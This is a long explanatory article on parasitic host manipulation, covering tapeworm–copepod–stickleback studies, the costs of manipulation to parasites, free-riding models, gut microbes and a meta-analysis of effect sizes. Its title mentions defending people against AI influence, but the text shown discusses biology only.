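# Why parasites do not fully control their hosts: host defences, the limits of manipulation, and defending people against AI influence

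## What is parasitic manipulation, and what can a host do about it?

A parasite lives on or inside another organism, its host, and feeds at the host's expense. Most of the harm comes from the parasite taking food, damaging tissue and setting off an immune response that uses energy. Some parasites also change what the host does. A cricket with a mature hairworm inside it seeks out water and jumps in, and the worm emerges to breed there. An ant that carries the lancet liver fluke behaves normally by day, but when the temperature drops it climbs a blade of grass instead of returning to the nest. A grazing sheep may then swallow the ant, and the fluke can mature inside the sheep.

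Host manipulation is a change in a host's behaviour or body, caused by a parasite, that raises the parasite's fitness (its success in leaving descendants) beyond what ordinary exploitation would give. A tapeworm gains from absorbing its host's food, and the half-starved host may behave oddly, but that doesn't make the behaviour manipulation. *Parasites that Manipulate Their Hosts* (Thomas, Moore and colleagues, 2007) describes the manipulation hypothesis as the claim that natural selection favoured the behavioural change because it helps the parasite, usually by getting it into its next host, and that the change is not just a by-product of the parasite's other activities.

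The usual way of thinking about such cases comes from Richard Dawkins's *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). A phenotype is the observable body and behaviour that an organism's genes produce, and Dawkins argued that a gene's effects can reach outside the body that carries it. A cricket's leap can therefore be an effect of a hairworm's gene, and selection on the worm can shape the leap.

Hairworms and crickets can be in conflict without either intending it. Hairworms leave more offspring if their hosts end up in water, while crickets would probably leave more offspring if they stayed on dry land, so selection on the two species favours opposite behaviours in the cricket. A cricket trait that evolved because it reduces the harm done by the worm's adaptation would be a counter-adaptation. If the worm then evolved in response, and the cricket evolved again, the two would be coevolving, which means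 that each species repeatedly evolves in response to the other.

### Whose adaptation is it?

Thomas and colleagues recount that early researchers tended to assume that any odd behaviour in an infected animal benefited the parasite. Towards the end of the twentieth century, researchers began to insist on testing the alternative explanations, of which there are two main ones.

An infected host's behaviour may be a side effect of illness rather than an adaptation of the parasite or the host. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that matures in cats, reduces a rat's innate fear of cats and their smell, which seems likely to help the parasite get from rat to cat. In people, the same infection is associated with slight personality changes and reduced psychomotor performance. These changes do not help the parasite, because cats do not normally hunt people. Thomas and colleagues leave open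 whether the human changes come from a mechanism that evolved in rodents and misfires in people, or are simply pathology.

The behaviour may instead be the host's own adaptation. Sick bodies respond with fever, rest and loss of appetite, and most of the behavioural changes that parasites cause in people are identical to some part of this sickness behaviour. The host's response can even kill it. Biologists have seen infected ants walk away from their relatives and die alone, which may protect the colony, whose members share the dying ant's genes. Some fungi also make ants leave home and die, but near the top of a plant, where the wind spreads the spores. An observer who only saw a sick ant leave could not tell whether its death would benefit its own genes or the parasite's.

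Jensen, Weidner and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive host responses to infection can resemble parasitic manipulation*, built a model in which manipulation was impossible and still found most of its supposed signs. The model describes a young fish that has to survive to adulthood. For each week, the computer finds the best levels of three hormone functions, which govern appetite, growth and metabolic rate, given the fish's length, its energy reserves and the food available. Searching for food exposes the fish to predators, but a bigger fish is safer, and oxygen used for digestion and growth is not available for escape.

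To this existing model Jensen and colleagues added a single term, the energy that a parasite drains:

P_parasite = k × P_structure

Here P_structure is the metabolic rate of the fish's body at an intermediate hormone level, and k is the parasite's level of exploitation, which ran from 0 in an uninfected fish to 0.75 in a heavily infected one. Apart from this exploitation, the parasite does nothing to the fish. It releases no chemicals and does not act on the fish's nerves. The fish cannot get rid of the parasite. It can only adjust its hormones, and the optimum it reaches is the best for the fish alone.

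The infected fish became hungrier, foraged more and had a higher metabolism. Where food was plentiful, they also grew faster and had larger energy reserves than uninfected fish. Predators caught more of them. Researchers have often attributed both fast growth after infection (called gigantism when extreme) and reckless foraging to manipulation.

Several of the changes also helped the parasite. For a parasite that still needs its host alive, lifetime energy gain peaked at an intermediate level of exploitation. For one ready to pass into the fish's predator, the expected rate of transmission kept rising with exploitation. So an observer who showed that the parasite benefits from a behaviour could still mistake the host's own response for manipulation by the parasite.

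A model can only show that this is possible, and in this one the fish does not reproduce and the parasite does not evolve. But one of its predictions would fit a puzzling observation in sticklebacks (small fish that carry a tapeworm described below). When food was scarce, heavily infected fish in the model grew more slowly than healthy ones while still taking more risks. In a laboratory with unlimited food, infected sticklebacks grew faster and had liver reserves up to 17% heavier, while under natural conditions infection was associated with reduced growth.

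Jensen and colleagues accept that manipulation exists. They consider it beyond dispute in insects that protect the pupae of parasitoids, which are insects whose young feed on a host, and in "zombie ants" that spread fungal spores. They also describe a middle ground, in which a parasite could drain its host harder once it was ready to move on. The host's own response to hunger would then push it into risky foraging at just the right time for the parasite. Selection should favour parasites that do this, and the resulting behaviour would be an adaptation of both host and parasite.

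### A tapeworm with three hosts

Research on the tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* has done more than research on most parasites to sort out these possibilities. The worm needs three hosts in turn. Its larva first infects a copepod, a tiny freshwater crustacean. A three-spined stickleback must then eat the copepod, and a bird must eat the stickleback, because the worm reproduces only in a bird's gut. This route, in which the next host eats the current one, is called trophic transmission.

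The larva in the copepod dies if a fish eats the copepod before the larva can infect the fish, or if the copepod dies of something else. While the larva is still developing, it makes the copepod less active, so fish find the copepod less often. Once the larva can infect a fish, the copepod becomes more active again and a stickleback is more likely to eat it. *When to Go* (Hammerschmidt, Koch and colleagues, 2009) combined a model with experiments and found that the switch comes at about the age when moving to the fish is best for the worm, as measured by its performance in the fish, its reproduction in the final host and the fitness of the next generation.

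Some parasites make their host less likely to be eaten until they are ready to infect the next one. *Suppression of predation on the intermediate host by two trophically-transmitted parasites* (Weinreich, Benesh and Milinski, 2012) reports prey-choice experiments in which sticklebacks ate fewer copepods with immature tapeworms than uninfected ones. A roundworm that also travels from copepod to fish had a similar effect, although the two worms are not closely related. Weinreich and colleagues add that this protection seems weaker than the increase in predation that worms commonly cause once they are infective.

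The evidence that the worm raises its host's activity once it becomes infective is mixed. In *When parasites disagree*, Hafer and Milinski (2015) infected laboratory-bred copepods, dropped their plate by 3 millimetres to imitate a predator's failed attack, and recorded whether each animal moved in each two-second interval of a minute soon afterwards. Copepods with a young worm were clearly less active than uninfected ones from about day 4 to day 9 after infection. Activity then climbed as the worm became infective, but in copepods with one worm it only returned to the level of uninfected animals. Hammerschmidt and colleagues had found a rise above normal, mostly in how quickly a copepod started moving again after a scare. It is therefore safest to say that the worm raises its host's activity compared with the earlier, suppressed stage.

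Is any of it manipulation? Several kinds of evidence bear on this, and none is enough alone.

To test whether a parasite changes its host's behaviour, experimenters have to do the infecting. A survey of wild animals cannot show whether the infection or the behaviour came first, since copepods that take more risks may simply swallow more larvae. Both the copepod and the stickleback experiments avoided this problem by using laboratory-bred animals and assigning which ones to infect.

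The timing and direction of the change also suggest manipulation. A worm takes energy throughout its growth, and a hungry animal should search harder for food, so if energy drain were the only cause, the copepod should be more active from the start. Instead, it slows down until the worm becomes infective and no longer benefits from the slowness. A general stress response could also slow the copepod, but it would have to end at just that point. The later rise in activity is weaker evidence because, as Hafer and Milinski point out, hunger alone might explain it once the suppression stops.

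Hafer and Milinski's cleverest test used worms with opposed interests. They put an infective worm and one a week younger into the same copepod, so a fish that ate the copepod would become the older worm's next host but kill the younger one. The younger worm markedly slows its host when alone, so if both worms kept their usual effects, the copepod's activity should have fallen between the levels seen with each worm separately. Instead, the younger worm had no detectable effect, even when Hafer and Milinski used two whose combined volume roughly matched the older worm's. Ordinary sickness would not explain this, and they conclude that the older worm sabotages the younger one by suppressing its manipulation. They could not identify the substance responsible, and Jensen and colleagues note that for most suspected manipulators nobody has worked out which of the host's own pathways the parasite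 uses.

The same kind of test gave the opposite answer in the worm's next host, the stickleback. Infected sticklebacks take more risks around birds, which could be manipulation. Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites*, gave sticklebacks a worm on day 0, on day 31, on both days or on neither, and had a model heron strike at them as they fed. Fish with two worms were bolder than fish with one. In the first two rounds of tests, when the younger worm could not yet have survived in a bird, fish with both worms ate more after the attack than fish with only the older one. A worm that young should not evolve to make its host easier for a bird to catch. But two worms take more energy than one, and hunger would produce the same result.

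Hafer and Milinski then tested the hunger explanation directly by feeding the fish. If the worm truly manipulates its host, infected fish should stay bolder even when full. Infected fish that had eaten their fill were no bolder than uninfected ones, which fits energy drain. But in this second experiment infection didn't make starved fish bolder either, perhaps because these fish were older and larger. Since infection had no effect for feeding to remove, the test could show little, and the argument depends mostly on the two-worm result. *The parasite Schistocephalus solidus secretes proteins with putative host manipulation functions*, a paper from 2021, still treats the question as open, because the worm may act on the fish directly but nobody has demonstrated that the changes in the fish's behaviour are adaptive for the worm.

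So the evidence best supports the view that the worm manipulates its first host but only makes its second host, a fish, hungry. If so, the fish cannot have evolved to resist manipulation by this worm, and behaviour that looks like successful manipulation may be a host's way of coping with infection.

### Where a host can intervene

An infection gives the host four openings, roughly in this order:

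1. It can avoid infection. Animals stay away from certain places and foods, and disgust probably serves this purpose.
2. It can kill the parasite or keep its numbers down, through the immune system, grooming, a raised body temperature or self-medication.
3. It can keep its normal behaviour although the parasite is alive inside it.
4. It can reduce the damage that the infection or the manipulation does.

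The first two are forms of resistance to infection, which is a host's ability to keep a parasite out, kill it or limit its numbers. The third is resistance to manipulation. The fourth is tolerance, a host's ability to lose less fitness at a given level of infection or manipulation.

Usage varies between papers, and the glossary of Jensen and colleagues has no separate entry for resistance to manipulation. By their definitions, an infected copepod that swam normally and so escaped part of the cost would count as tolerant. Separating resistance to manipulation from tolerance is useful because they affect the worm differently. A copepod that resisted an infective worm's manipulation would keep the worm from reaching its fish host, so worms that could overcome this resistance would have an advantage. Selection experiments on copepods concern this trait. Tolerance does not harm the parasite, so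 it creates no such selection pressure.

Tolerance comes in several forms. The model fish that ate more to make up for what the parasite took were compensating. A host might also evolve a bypass, a new trait that reduces the harm from the manipulation without stopping it. Some hosts breed earlier, before the parasite ruins their chances of breeding later.

All of these defences have a downside for the host. Immune defence, for instance, takes energy from growth and reproduction whether or not a parasite arrives. Hafer and Milinski describe *S. solidus* as very rare in its copepod host, so most copepods would never use a defence against it. A copepod that does meet the worm and gets eaten, however, loses any further chance to reproduce. Every adult worm, by contrast, has passed through a copepod.

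It is not obvious which of these facts should matter more over many generations. The title of a 1994 paper by the parasitologists Robert Poulin, Jacques Brodeur and Janice Moore asks whether manipulated hosts should always lose.

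## What does manipulation cost the parasite?

One reason hosts need not always lose is that manipulation takes energy, and a parasite has a limited supply. Energy it uses to change its host's behaviour, for instance by making chemicals that act on the host's nerves, cannot go to growth or eggs. In *The evolution of parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, Poulin (1994) argued that natural selection should therefore favour manipulation only up to the point where a little more effort would lose the parasite as much in growth and eggs as it gained in transmission. Poulin called this level the optimal manipulative effort.

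A small model illustrates the argument. It is simpler than anything in the literature, and its numbers do not describe any real parasite. Suppose that a parasite spends a share m of its resources on manipulation and the rest, 1 − m, on growth and eggs. Its chance of reaching the next host is p if it does not manipulate at all, and the chance rises in a straight line with effort, up to p + b if it spends everything. Its fitness W is then what it has left for reproduction multiplied by its chance of getting to reproduce:

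W(m) = (1 − m)(p + bm)

A parasite that spent everything (m = 1) would have the best possible chance of transmission and nothing left to reproduce with, so its fitness would be zero. A small increase in m loses the parasite fitness at the rate p + bm and gains it fitness at the rate b(1 − m). Fitness peaks where the two rates are equal, which gives the best effort:

m* = (b − p) / 2b

If b is smaller than p, the result is negative, which means that the parasite does best not to manipulate.

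A parasite that rarely reaches its next host unaided (p = 0.1, b = 0.6) does best with an effort of 0.42. This gives it a 0.35 chance of transmission, half of the 0.7 it could reach, and doubles its fitness from 0.10 to 0.20. For a parasite that spreads well without manipulation (p = 0.4, same b), the best effort is 0.17, and fitness rises only from 0.40 to 0.42.

In the model, host resistance to manipulation lowers b. If resistance halves b in the first example, the parasite's best level of effort drops to 0.33 and its fitness to 0.13. If resistance cuts b by five sixths, to 0.1, manipulation no longer increases the parasite's fitness, even though the host has not blocked it completely. For the parasite that travels well, cutting b by one third is enough to remove the benefit of manipulation.

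Poulin's own predictions compare populations of one parasite species, or closely related species. He expected more effort on manipulation where passive transmission is lower, which is the effect of p in the model. He also expected more where fewer parasites typically share a host, where the infected host or the parasite inside it has a shorter life, where the parasite produces fewer eggs, and where a larger share of hosts is infected. A short life plausibly has the same effect as a low p, because it leaves less time for passive transmission. The model is too simple to include the share of infected hosts.

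The model also relies on a weak assumption, that full manipulation would use up all the parasite's resources. If it instead used only a share c of them, W(m) would be (1 − cm)(p + bm). With p = 0.1 and b = 0.6, the parasite should then manipulate as hard as it can whenever c is below about 0.46. So manipulation must use a large share of the parasite's resources before selection favours holding back, and only measurement can show whether it does.

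### Three measurements

Researchers have seldom tried to measure the physiological cost of manipulation to the parasite. Maure (2011), in *Les coûts de la manipulation parasitaire*, knew of only one earlier study that had addressed it directly. In that study, hairworms, which send crickets into water, were less fertile the longer they had manipulated their hosts. But the worms that had manipulated longest could also have been the oldest, and age alone might have reduced their fertility.

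A second measurement comes from the thorny-headed worm *Pomphorhynchus laevis*. Its larva lives in a gammarid, a small, shrimp-like freshwater crustacean, and the adult lives in a fish. Gammarids normally avoid light, but infected ones tend to move towards it, which makes them easier for fish to catch. In *Co-variation between the intensity of behavioural manipulation and parasite development time*, Franceschi, Bollache and colleagues (2010) infected gammarids from a population that had no experience of the worm. They used larvae from different worm families to look for inherited differences, and ran the experiment once in spring and once in winter. They recorded how well the larvae infected their hosts, how long they took to develop, and how the hosts responded to light, both soon after the larvae became able to infect a fish and later.

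The fastest-growing worms could not quickly reverse their host's response to light. They were ready to infect a fish early, but the gammarids they lived in did not yet behave in a way that would get them eaten. Slower worms took longer to develop but ended up in a host more likely to be eaten by a fish. Franceschi and colleagues conclude that a worm cannot maximise both its growth and its manipulation of the host.

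This is a correlation, and the experiment only modestly supports the idea that the trade-off is inherited. The differences between worm families were smaller than those due to some environmental factor, which Franceschi and colleagues could not identify. Selection can act on a trade-off only to the extent that worms inherit different positions on it.

The third and most detailed measurement comes from the wasp *Dinocampus coccinellae*. The female lays a single egg in a spotted ladybird. The larva feeds inside for about 20 days, then forces its way out through the abdomen and spins a cocoon between the ladybird's legs. Unusually for the host of a parasitoid, the ladybird is still alive. It stops walking and feeding, stays on top of the cocoon and twitches when something disturbs it. The adult wasp emerges about eight days later.

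Maure, Brodeur and colleagues (2011), in *The cost of a bodyguard*, first tested whether the ladybird protects the wasp. According to Live Science's *Gruesome Tale*, they reared more than 4,000 ladybirds, let wasps lay eggs in them and divided the resulting cocoons into three groups. They removed the ladybird from one group, killed it but left it in place in another, and left it alive in the third. Each cocoon then spent 15 minutes with a predatory green lacewing. The lacewings ate every cocoon that had no ladybird and, as National Geographic's *Wasps, ladybirds and the perils of hiring zombie bodyguards* reports, about 85% of those under a dead one. They ate about 35% of the cocoons under a living ladybird, so most of the protection depends on the ladybird being alive. The test doesn't show how much a living ladybird protects cocoons outdoors, where a cocoon may meet no lacewing, or several.

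Maure and colleagues then counted the mature eggs in each wasp when it emerged and compared the number with how long its ladybird had survived on guard. Wasps with longer-lived guards had fewer eggs but lived as long as the other wasps. After the egg counts were adjusted for the wasp's size, its time in the cocoon, and the size and sex of the ladybird, the length of guarding accounted for about 22% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.219, P = 0.0137). The adjustment for time in the cocoon makes it less likely that age explains the result, as it might in the hairworms.

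Nobody controlled how long each ladybird lived, so this too is a correlation. But the most obvious confounding factor, the ladybird's condition, should produce the opposite pattern. A ladybird in good condition should feed the larva better and also survive longer, so longer guarding should go with more eggs. Finding fewer suggests that the wasp and its guard compete for the same food. A more serious doubt, which Maure raised herself, is that the wasps may produce more eggs later in life. If they did, a low count at emergence would overstate what the wasp loses.

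### Leaving enough for the host

Manipulating the ladybird could weaken the wasp in either of two ways. Maure suspected that the larva leaves behind a venom that makes the ladybird twitch, and venom takes energy to make. But National Geographic reports that she found another explanation simpler. A larva that ate everything would grow into a stronger adult, but the ladybird guarding it would die, so it has to leave some of the ladybird uneaten, enough for about a quarter of them to recover.

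Maure, Brodeur and colleagues (2013), in *How much energy should manipulative parasites leave to their hosts*, developed this second explanation into a general hypothesis. A manipulated host needs energy to carry out the behaviour that benefits the parasite, so the parasite must first divide the host's resources between the host and itself, then divide its own share between manipulation and growth. Poulin's argument concerned the second division. If the hypothesis is right, a parasite might give up a lot of resources to manipulate its host even if the chemicals it uses take little energy to make.

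The wasp can make the first division only once, because it cannot feed on the ladybird after leaving it. Many other parasites stay inside a host that goes on eating, so the host can replace some of what the manipulation uses up. The resources lost to manipulation should also depend on the behaviour. A caterpillar that defends a wasp's cocoons by thrashing its head violently presumably uses far more energy than an ant that hangs on to a blade of grass, though the ant cannot feed while it hangs there.

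Some indirect evidence fits this idea. Several worms that mature in birds change the behaviour of their crustacean hosts and also increase the hosts' fat and glycogen (stored sugar), and these extra reserves might supply the energy for the new behaviour. Maure and colleagues note that no experiment has shown this. They also expected parasites to manipulate hosts in poor condition less intensively, which might explain part of the variation between infected animals in the wild, perhaps including the effect of an unknown environmental factor like the one in the gammarids.

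When they wrote, however, the ladybird was the only case that supported the hypothesis, and nobody had measured how much energy any manipulated behaviour uses. They proposed measuring it with a virus that infects gypsy moth caterpillars. The virus makes a caterpillar climb to the top of its tree before it dies, liquefies and releases millions of virus particles. Researchers had already found the gene responsible, and caterpillars infected with a virus that lacks it do not climb. An experimenter could therefore measure how much energy the climbing uses by comparing two infections that differ only in that gene.

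Maure's 2011 and 2013 reviews together cite three studies of the direct costs of manipulation. All three are correlational, and their results agree in direction. None shows how much fitness a parasite loses for a given amount of manipulation, which determines whether selection should limit manipulation.

### Paying with a higher risk of death

Some biologists have doubted that the costs matter much. Thomas, Adamo and Moore argued in a 2005 review that whether manipulation has a cost, and how large it is, depends on the mechanism. Some parasites seem to disturb their host's behaviour simply by being in the right organ at the right time. And when a host takes risks because it is hungry, as the infected sticklebacks may do, the parasite needs to do nothing beyond its ordinary feeding.

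Poulin, Fredensborg and colleagues (2005) replied in *The true cost of host manipulation by parasites* that this counts only energy, whereas selection acts on fitness. A parasite that is more likely to die because it manipulates bears a cost even if it uses no extra energy, and nobody can convert a risk of death into units of energy.

There is better evidence for this kind of disadvantage. Larvae of the fluke *Microphallus papillorobustus* infect gammarids and must then reach a water bird. Larvae that settle in the gammarid's head make it swim to the surface when disturbed, while those in the abdomen do not affect its behaviour. The gammarid's immune system encloses and kills larvae in the head more often than those in the abdomen.

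Another fluke, *Curtuteria australis*, settles in the foot that a cockle uses to bury itself. Larvae near the tip interfere with burrowing, which makes the cockle easier prey for the oystercatcher, the bird in which the fluke matures. But small fish bite off the tips of cockles' feet, and any larvae they swallow die. Larvae at the base of the foot are safer but don't affect burrowing.

The model above also covers such risks if 1 − m stands for the parasite's chance of surviving its own manipulation instead of the resources it has left. The equation and the best level of effort stay the same. This partly answers the objection about mechanisms that use few resources, because a larva that manipulates its host only by being in the right place may also be in the most dangerous place.

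### Parasites that let others pay

The cockle's foot also shows how a parasite can avoid the burden of manipulation altogether. Larvae at the base of the foot do nothing to strand the cockle, but they benefit as free-riders because an oystercatcher that eats the stranded cockle swallows every larva in its foot.

To see how free-riding affects the best level of effort, we can model n unrelated parasites that share one host and all benefit from the same behaviour, unlike the two tapeworms of different ages in one copepod. We assume that the chance of transmission depends on their average effort, which is reasonable if the host can support only a fixed total amount of parasite, so that each newcomer leaves less for the rest.

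Suppose that two such parasites, with p = 0.1 and b = 0.6, both manipulate at 0.42, the best effort for a parasite on its own. Each has a fitness of 0.20. If one stops, the average effort halves, but the idle parasite keeps all its resources and its fitness rises to 0.225. The other's falls to 0.13. Selection therefore favours doing less, until neither parasite can gain by changing its effort alone. That happens at

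m* = (b − np) / (b(n + 1))

For two parasites, the best effort is 0.22, and each has a fitness of 0.18, which is lower than if both had kept to 0.42. For six parasites, the best effort is zero.

The collapse depends on the assumption about averages. If every parasite instead brought its own full supply of resources, and the chance of transmission depended on their total effort, each would still do less as their number grew, but none would stop:

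| Unrelated parasites in the host | Best effort of each, if the average effort counts | Best effort of each, if the total effort counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.12 |

When manipulation depends on the parasites' total effort, six parasites together manipulate the host more than one would, even though each does much less. So free-riding alone doesn't protect a host that carries many parasites, but it does when the parasites also have to share a limited food supply.

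The best effort also depends on how closely the parasites in a host are related. If they are genetically identical, a gene that makes one of them save effort makes all of them save it, and the best effort returns to 0.42 whatever their number. For other close relatives, it lies between this value and the one for unrelated parasites. *Diversity and evolution of bodyguard manipulation* (Maure, Daoust and colleagues, 2013) describes wasps that lay several eggs in one caterpillar, which then guards the whole group of cocoons. For one of these wasps, *Glyptapanteles*, biologists have suggested that a few larvae stay in the caterpillar and control its movements while the others pupate outside. A larva that did so would sacrifice itself to protect its siblings. *Dinocampus* larvae don't face this choice, because each host has a single larva that makes all the effort and gets all the benefit.

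### The case against manipulation by gut microbes

The same reasoning applies to the popular idea that gut bacteria evolved to steer the behaviour of people and other mammals. Gut bacteria can affect behaviour, and several of the microbes that live in animals produce neurotransmitters, the chemicals that nerve cells use to signal to each other. These facts alone do not show that the bacteria evolved to steer their hosts.

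Johnson and Foster (2018), in *Why does the microbiome affect behaviour?*, argue that gut microbes are unlikely to manipulate their hosts' behaviour. Evolutionary theory predicts manipulation under certain conditions, but the genetically diverse community in a mammal's gut rarely seems to meet them. A strain that used resources to manipulate its host would lose out to strains that did not. Johnson also argued in *The Scientist* that producing a chemical to manipulate the host would slow a bacterium's growth, making it harder for the bacterium to persist in such a crowded place.

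In the model, n counts strains rather than cells, because cells of one strain are near-identical. Average effort is the better assumption because space and food in the gut are limited, and selection then favours manipulation only if b is greater than n times p. With 100 equally common strains, manipulation by all of them would have to raise their chance of transmission more than a hundredfold, which is impossible unless the chance without manipulation is below 1%.

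Competition inside the gut makes manipulation even harder to sustain. Flukes don't multiply in a cockle's foot, but bacteria go through many generations in one host. If manipulating the host made a strain grow 1% more slowly per generation than its rivals, the ratio of that strain to its rivals would fall to about 37% of its starting value after 100 generations. The manipulators could be rare by the time the bacteria had a chance to reach a new host.

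Johnson and Foster propose instead that microbes evolved to grow and compete in the gut, and that their effects on behaviour are side effects of this. For example, growing bacteria release short-chain fatty acids, which affect the brain. The host may also have adapted to its microbes so that its brain now needs them to function normally. In that case, removing them would change the host's behaviour even though no microbe had evolved to control it.

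The argument is theoretical, and it applies only to manipulation that puts the microbe at a disadvantage. A strain that made up nearly the whole community would face few free-riders. A substance that helped a bacterium grow could also spread through the gut and affect the host's behaviour as a side effect, with no added disadvantage to the bacterium. To apply the argument to a particular bacterium, researchers would have to grow a strain that makes the suspected chemical alongside an otherwise identical strain that doesn't, and see whether the first is outcompeted.

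## How precise is manipulation?

Costs and free-riding limit how much manipulation natural selection should favour, but we need data to know how much an infected host's behaviour changes and whether the change gets it eaten by the right predator. The largest data set on these questions comes from Hafer-Hahmann (2026), in *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*. It pools 207 studies of helminths (parasitic worms) that reach their next host when it eats their current one, covering 82 kinds of worm and 80 kinds of host.

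Hafer-Hahmann expressed each comparison of infected and uninfected hosts as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. A positive value means infected hosts moved, hid or looked in ways that should make them easier prey.

| Worms in the host | Average effect (d) | 95% range | Comparisons | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infective to the next host | 0.72 | 0.35 to 1.09 | 1,177 | 196 |
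| Not yet infective | 0.08 | −0.32 to 0.44 | 278 | 49 |
| Becoming infective | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.70 | 75 | 16 |
| Both stages together | 0.74 | 0.36 to 1.12 | 104 | 11 |

A d of 0.72 is a clear effect but far from full control. If behaviour follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen infected host would be at greater risk than a randomly chosen uninfected one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if infection had no effect. About one infected host in four would still behave more safely than the average uninfected host.

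Worms that are not yet infective should protect their hosts, as the young tapeworm does in copepods, but on average they had no detectable effect. Their effects probably differ between pairings of host and parasite, which accounted for about 19% of the variation in effects among these young worms, compared with less than 2% among infective worms. Protection may therefore occur only in certain pairings.

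The 0.72 average also includes side effects of illness and hunger, because Hafer-Hahmann counted any change that could plausibly make a predator's job easier. Only 34 of the 207 papers directly measured whether infected hosts were easier for predators to catch. For infective worms, these tests gave a d of 1.04, with a range of 0.31 to 1.82. Hafer-Hahmann concludes that behaviour is often a reasonable stand-in for predation. The overlap between the behaviour and predation results supports this on average, but it doesn't show whether a particular change in a particular host leads to more deaths.

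Her data offer little support for theories about what makes manipulation strong or weak. If Poulin's 1994 argument is right, parasites with poor chances of passive transmission should manipulate more, but none of her proxies for predation clearly predicted the strength of the effect. The worm's adult size, which might have shown a drawback to manipulation, didn't clearly predict it either. The proxies were crude because they described whole species, while predation varies between ponds.

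### Have the effects been exaggerated?

Small studies give noisy estimates, but if researchers published all of them, their results would scatter evenly around the same average as those of large studies. Hafer-Hahmann found that less precise studies of infective worms reported larger increases in risk, and less precise studies of young worms reported more protection. In both cases, the less precise studies showed more of the effect that researchers expected, which suggests that disappointing results often went unpublished. She adjusted for this statistically but still regards it as a concern.

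The method of infection may matter too. Infective worms had an average effect of 0.47 in experimentally infected hosts and 0.85 in naturally infected hosts. The evidence for this difference is tentative, because adding the method of infection did not clearly improve the model's predictions. But some wild animals may catch parasites because they already take risks, which would produce a difference like this.

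An earlier analysis, *Manipulation of host behaviour by parasites* (Poulin, 2000), raised a similar worry. It gathered 137 comparisons from 30 studies spanning about three decades and found that the reported effects had shrunk over time (rank correlation −0.32). The decline was clear only among parasites that benefit when a predator eats their host. Among the other parasites, where nobody was testing the manipulation hypothesis, the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. Fourteen measurements of how much more often predators took infected hosts also declined over time (−0.55).

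The predation figures may have fallen because researchers changed which parasites they studied. Early studies were largely of thorny-headed worms, which are strong manipulators, and later ones moved on to other parasites. Five of the first six predation measurements came from thorny-headed worms, but only one of the last eight did. This shift does not explain the fall in the behavioural figures, which shrank even among thorny-headed worms alone (−0.37). Poulin suspected that while the idea was new, authors and journals had favoured results that supported it.

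Hafer-Hahmann, whose data run to 2023, found no such decline for infective worms and infers that reported effects have stabilised. But a stable average can still be too high if results are filtered the same way every year. Poulin and Maure (2015) also warned that research was narrowing to a few host–parasite systems and that researchers were increasingly neglecting basic principles of sound testing. The most studied systems are probably the dramatic ones, so the average for all worms may be lower.

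### The wrong predator

A host that is easier for a fish to catch may also be easier for a crayfish to catch, and a worm that needs a fish will die in the crayfish, which biologists call a dead-end predator. In Hafer-Hahmann's data, infection still raised hosts' apparent risk when they faced a dead-end predator, with a d of 0.47, compared with 0.63 for a suitable predator or a general sign of danger and 0.29 for no predator. The range around 0.47 includes both of the other values, so we cannot tell from these data how well worms in general direct their hosts towards the right predator.

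Kaldonski, Perrot-Minnot and colleagues (2008) studied this in the gammarid *Gammarus pulex* in *Infection with acanthocephalans increases the vulnerability of Gammarus pulex*. They used three thorny-headed worms: *Pomphorhynchus laevis*, which matures in fish, its relative *P. tereticollis*, and *Polymorphus minutus*, which matures in water birds. They put infected and uninfected gammarids into small artificial habitats with either a crayfish or a water scorpion (a predatory insect), neither of which can host the worms.

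Only *P. laevis* made gammarids more vulnerable to the crayfish. When there was nowhere to hide, the water scorpion caught infected gammarids more often than uninfected ones, whichever worm they carried. When there was a refuge, gammarids carrying either *Pomphorhynchus* species were still easier to catch than uninfected ones, but those carrying *Polymorphus minutus* were harder to catch.

Other work on *P. minutus* suggests that some manipulation is fairly precise. Thomas, Poulin and Brodeur (2010), in *Host manipulation by parasites*, cite a finding that infected gammarids swim up to 35% faster when fleeing a predatory crustacean that cannot host the worm. But a parasite may not need to be so precise. *Non-Specific Manipulation of Gammarid Behaviour by P. minutus Parasite* reports that non-specific changes in behaviour still increased predation by birds.

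### When the losses cancel the gain

The fluke that strands cockles on the surface can suffer large losses in the field. For *Parasite-induced trophic facilitation exploited by a non-host predator*, Mouritsen and Poulin (2003) collected about 35 surface, 35 half-buried and 35 fully buried cockles from a sand flat in Otago Harbour, New Zealand. Fish had recently bitten the feet of 83% of the surface cockles, 38% of the half-buried ones and 14% of the buried ones.

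To identify the species, they laid about 200 cockles on the sand in front of an underwater camera and filmed for 52 minutes. Fish called spotties tried to feed there about four times a minute, but only three times in total over a bare patch next to the cockles.

The fish, rather than the flukes, might be stranding the cockles, since a cockle with a bitten foot can't dig. However, surface cockles with unbitten feet carried more larvae than buried ones. Only six cockles were in this group, but the result fits the earlier evidence that heavy infection comes first.

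Mouritsen and Poulin estimated that spotties ate 17.1% of the larvae in stranded cockles, whelks (predatory snails) took another 3.7%, and only 2.5% reached a bird. About eight larvae were therefore lost for each one transmitted. This ratio is approximate because the figures for birds and whelks depend on the team's unpublished observations, and some larvae may survive in a whelk. Most of the remaining 77% or so get another chance of reaching a bird, because the cockle regrows its foot in about 18 days, buries itself and goes on accumulating larvae.

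Eight losses for each success sounds like a failed strategy, but the proper comparison is with a larva that leaves its cockle buried. Suppose that birds are k times as likely to eat a manipulated host as a normal one, and that dead-end predators remove a share L of the parasites first. Manipulation then pays if

k(1 − L) > 1

Birds take cockles on the surface five to seven times as often as buried ones (k = 5 to 7). At those values, dead-end predators would have to remove more than 80% to 86% of the larvae to cancel the gain from manipulation, but the estimated loss is about 21%. If birds found buried cockles just as easily (k = 1), any loss to dead-end predators would make manipulation a disadvantage.

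Mouritsen and Poulin argue that the outcome depends on what else the birds eat. In the Avon-Heathcote Estuary, about 350 km to the north, cockles make up 90–95% of the oystercatchers' diet, so the birds would eat roughly as many without manipulation. After the fish have fed, cockles on the surface carry about as many larvae as buried ones. Stranding them on the surface therefore does not increase the fluke's transmission, and the fish reduce the fluke's population by about 14.5%. In Otago Harbour the birds seem to eat cockles as a supplement to other prey, so easily caught cockles add to the number they eat, and manipulation can benefit the fluke despite the fish.

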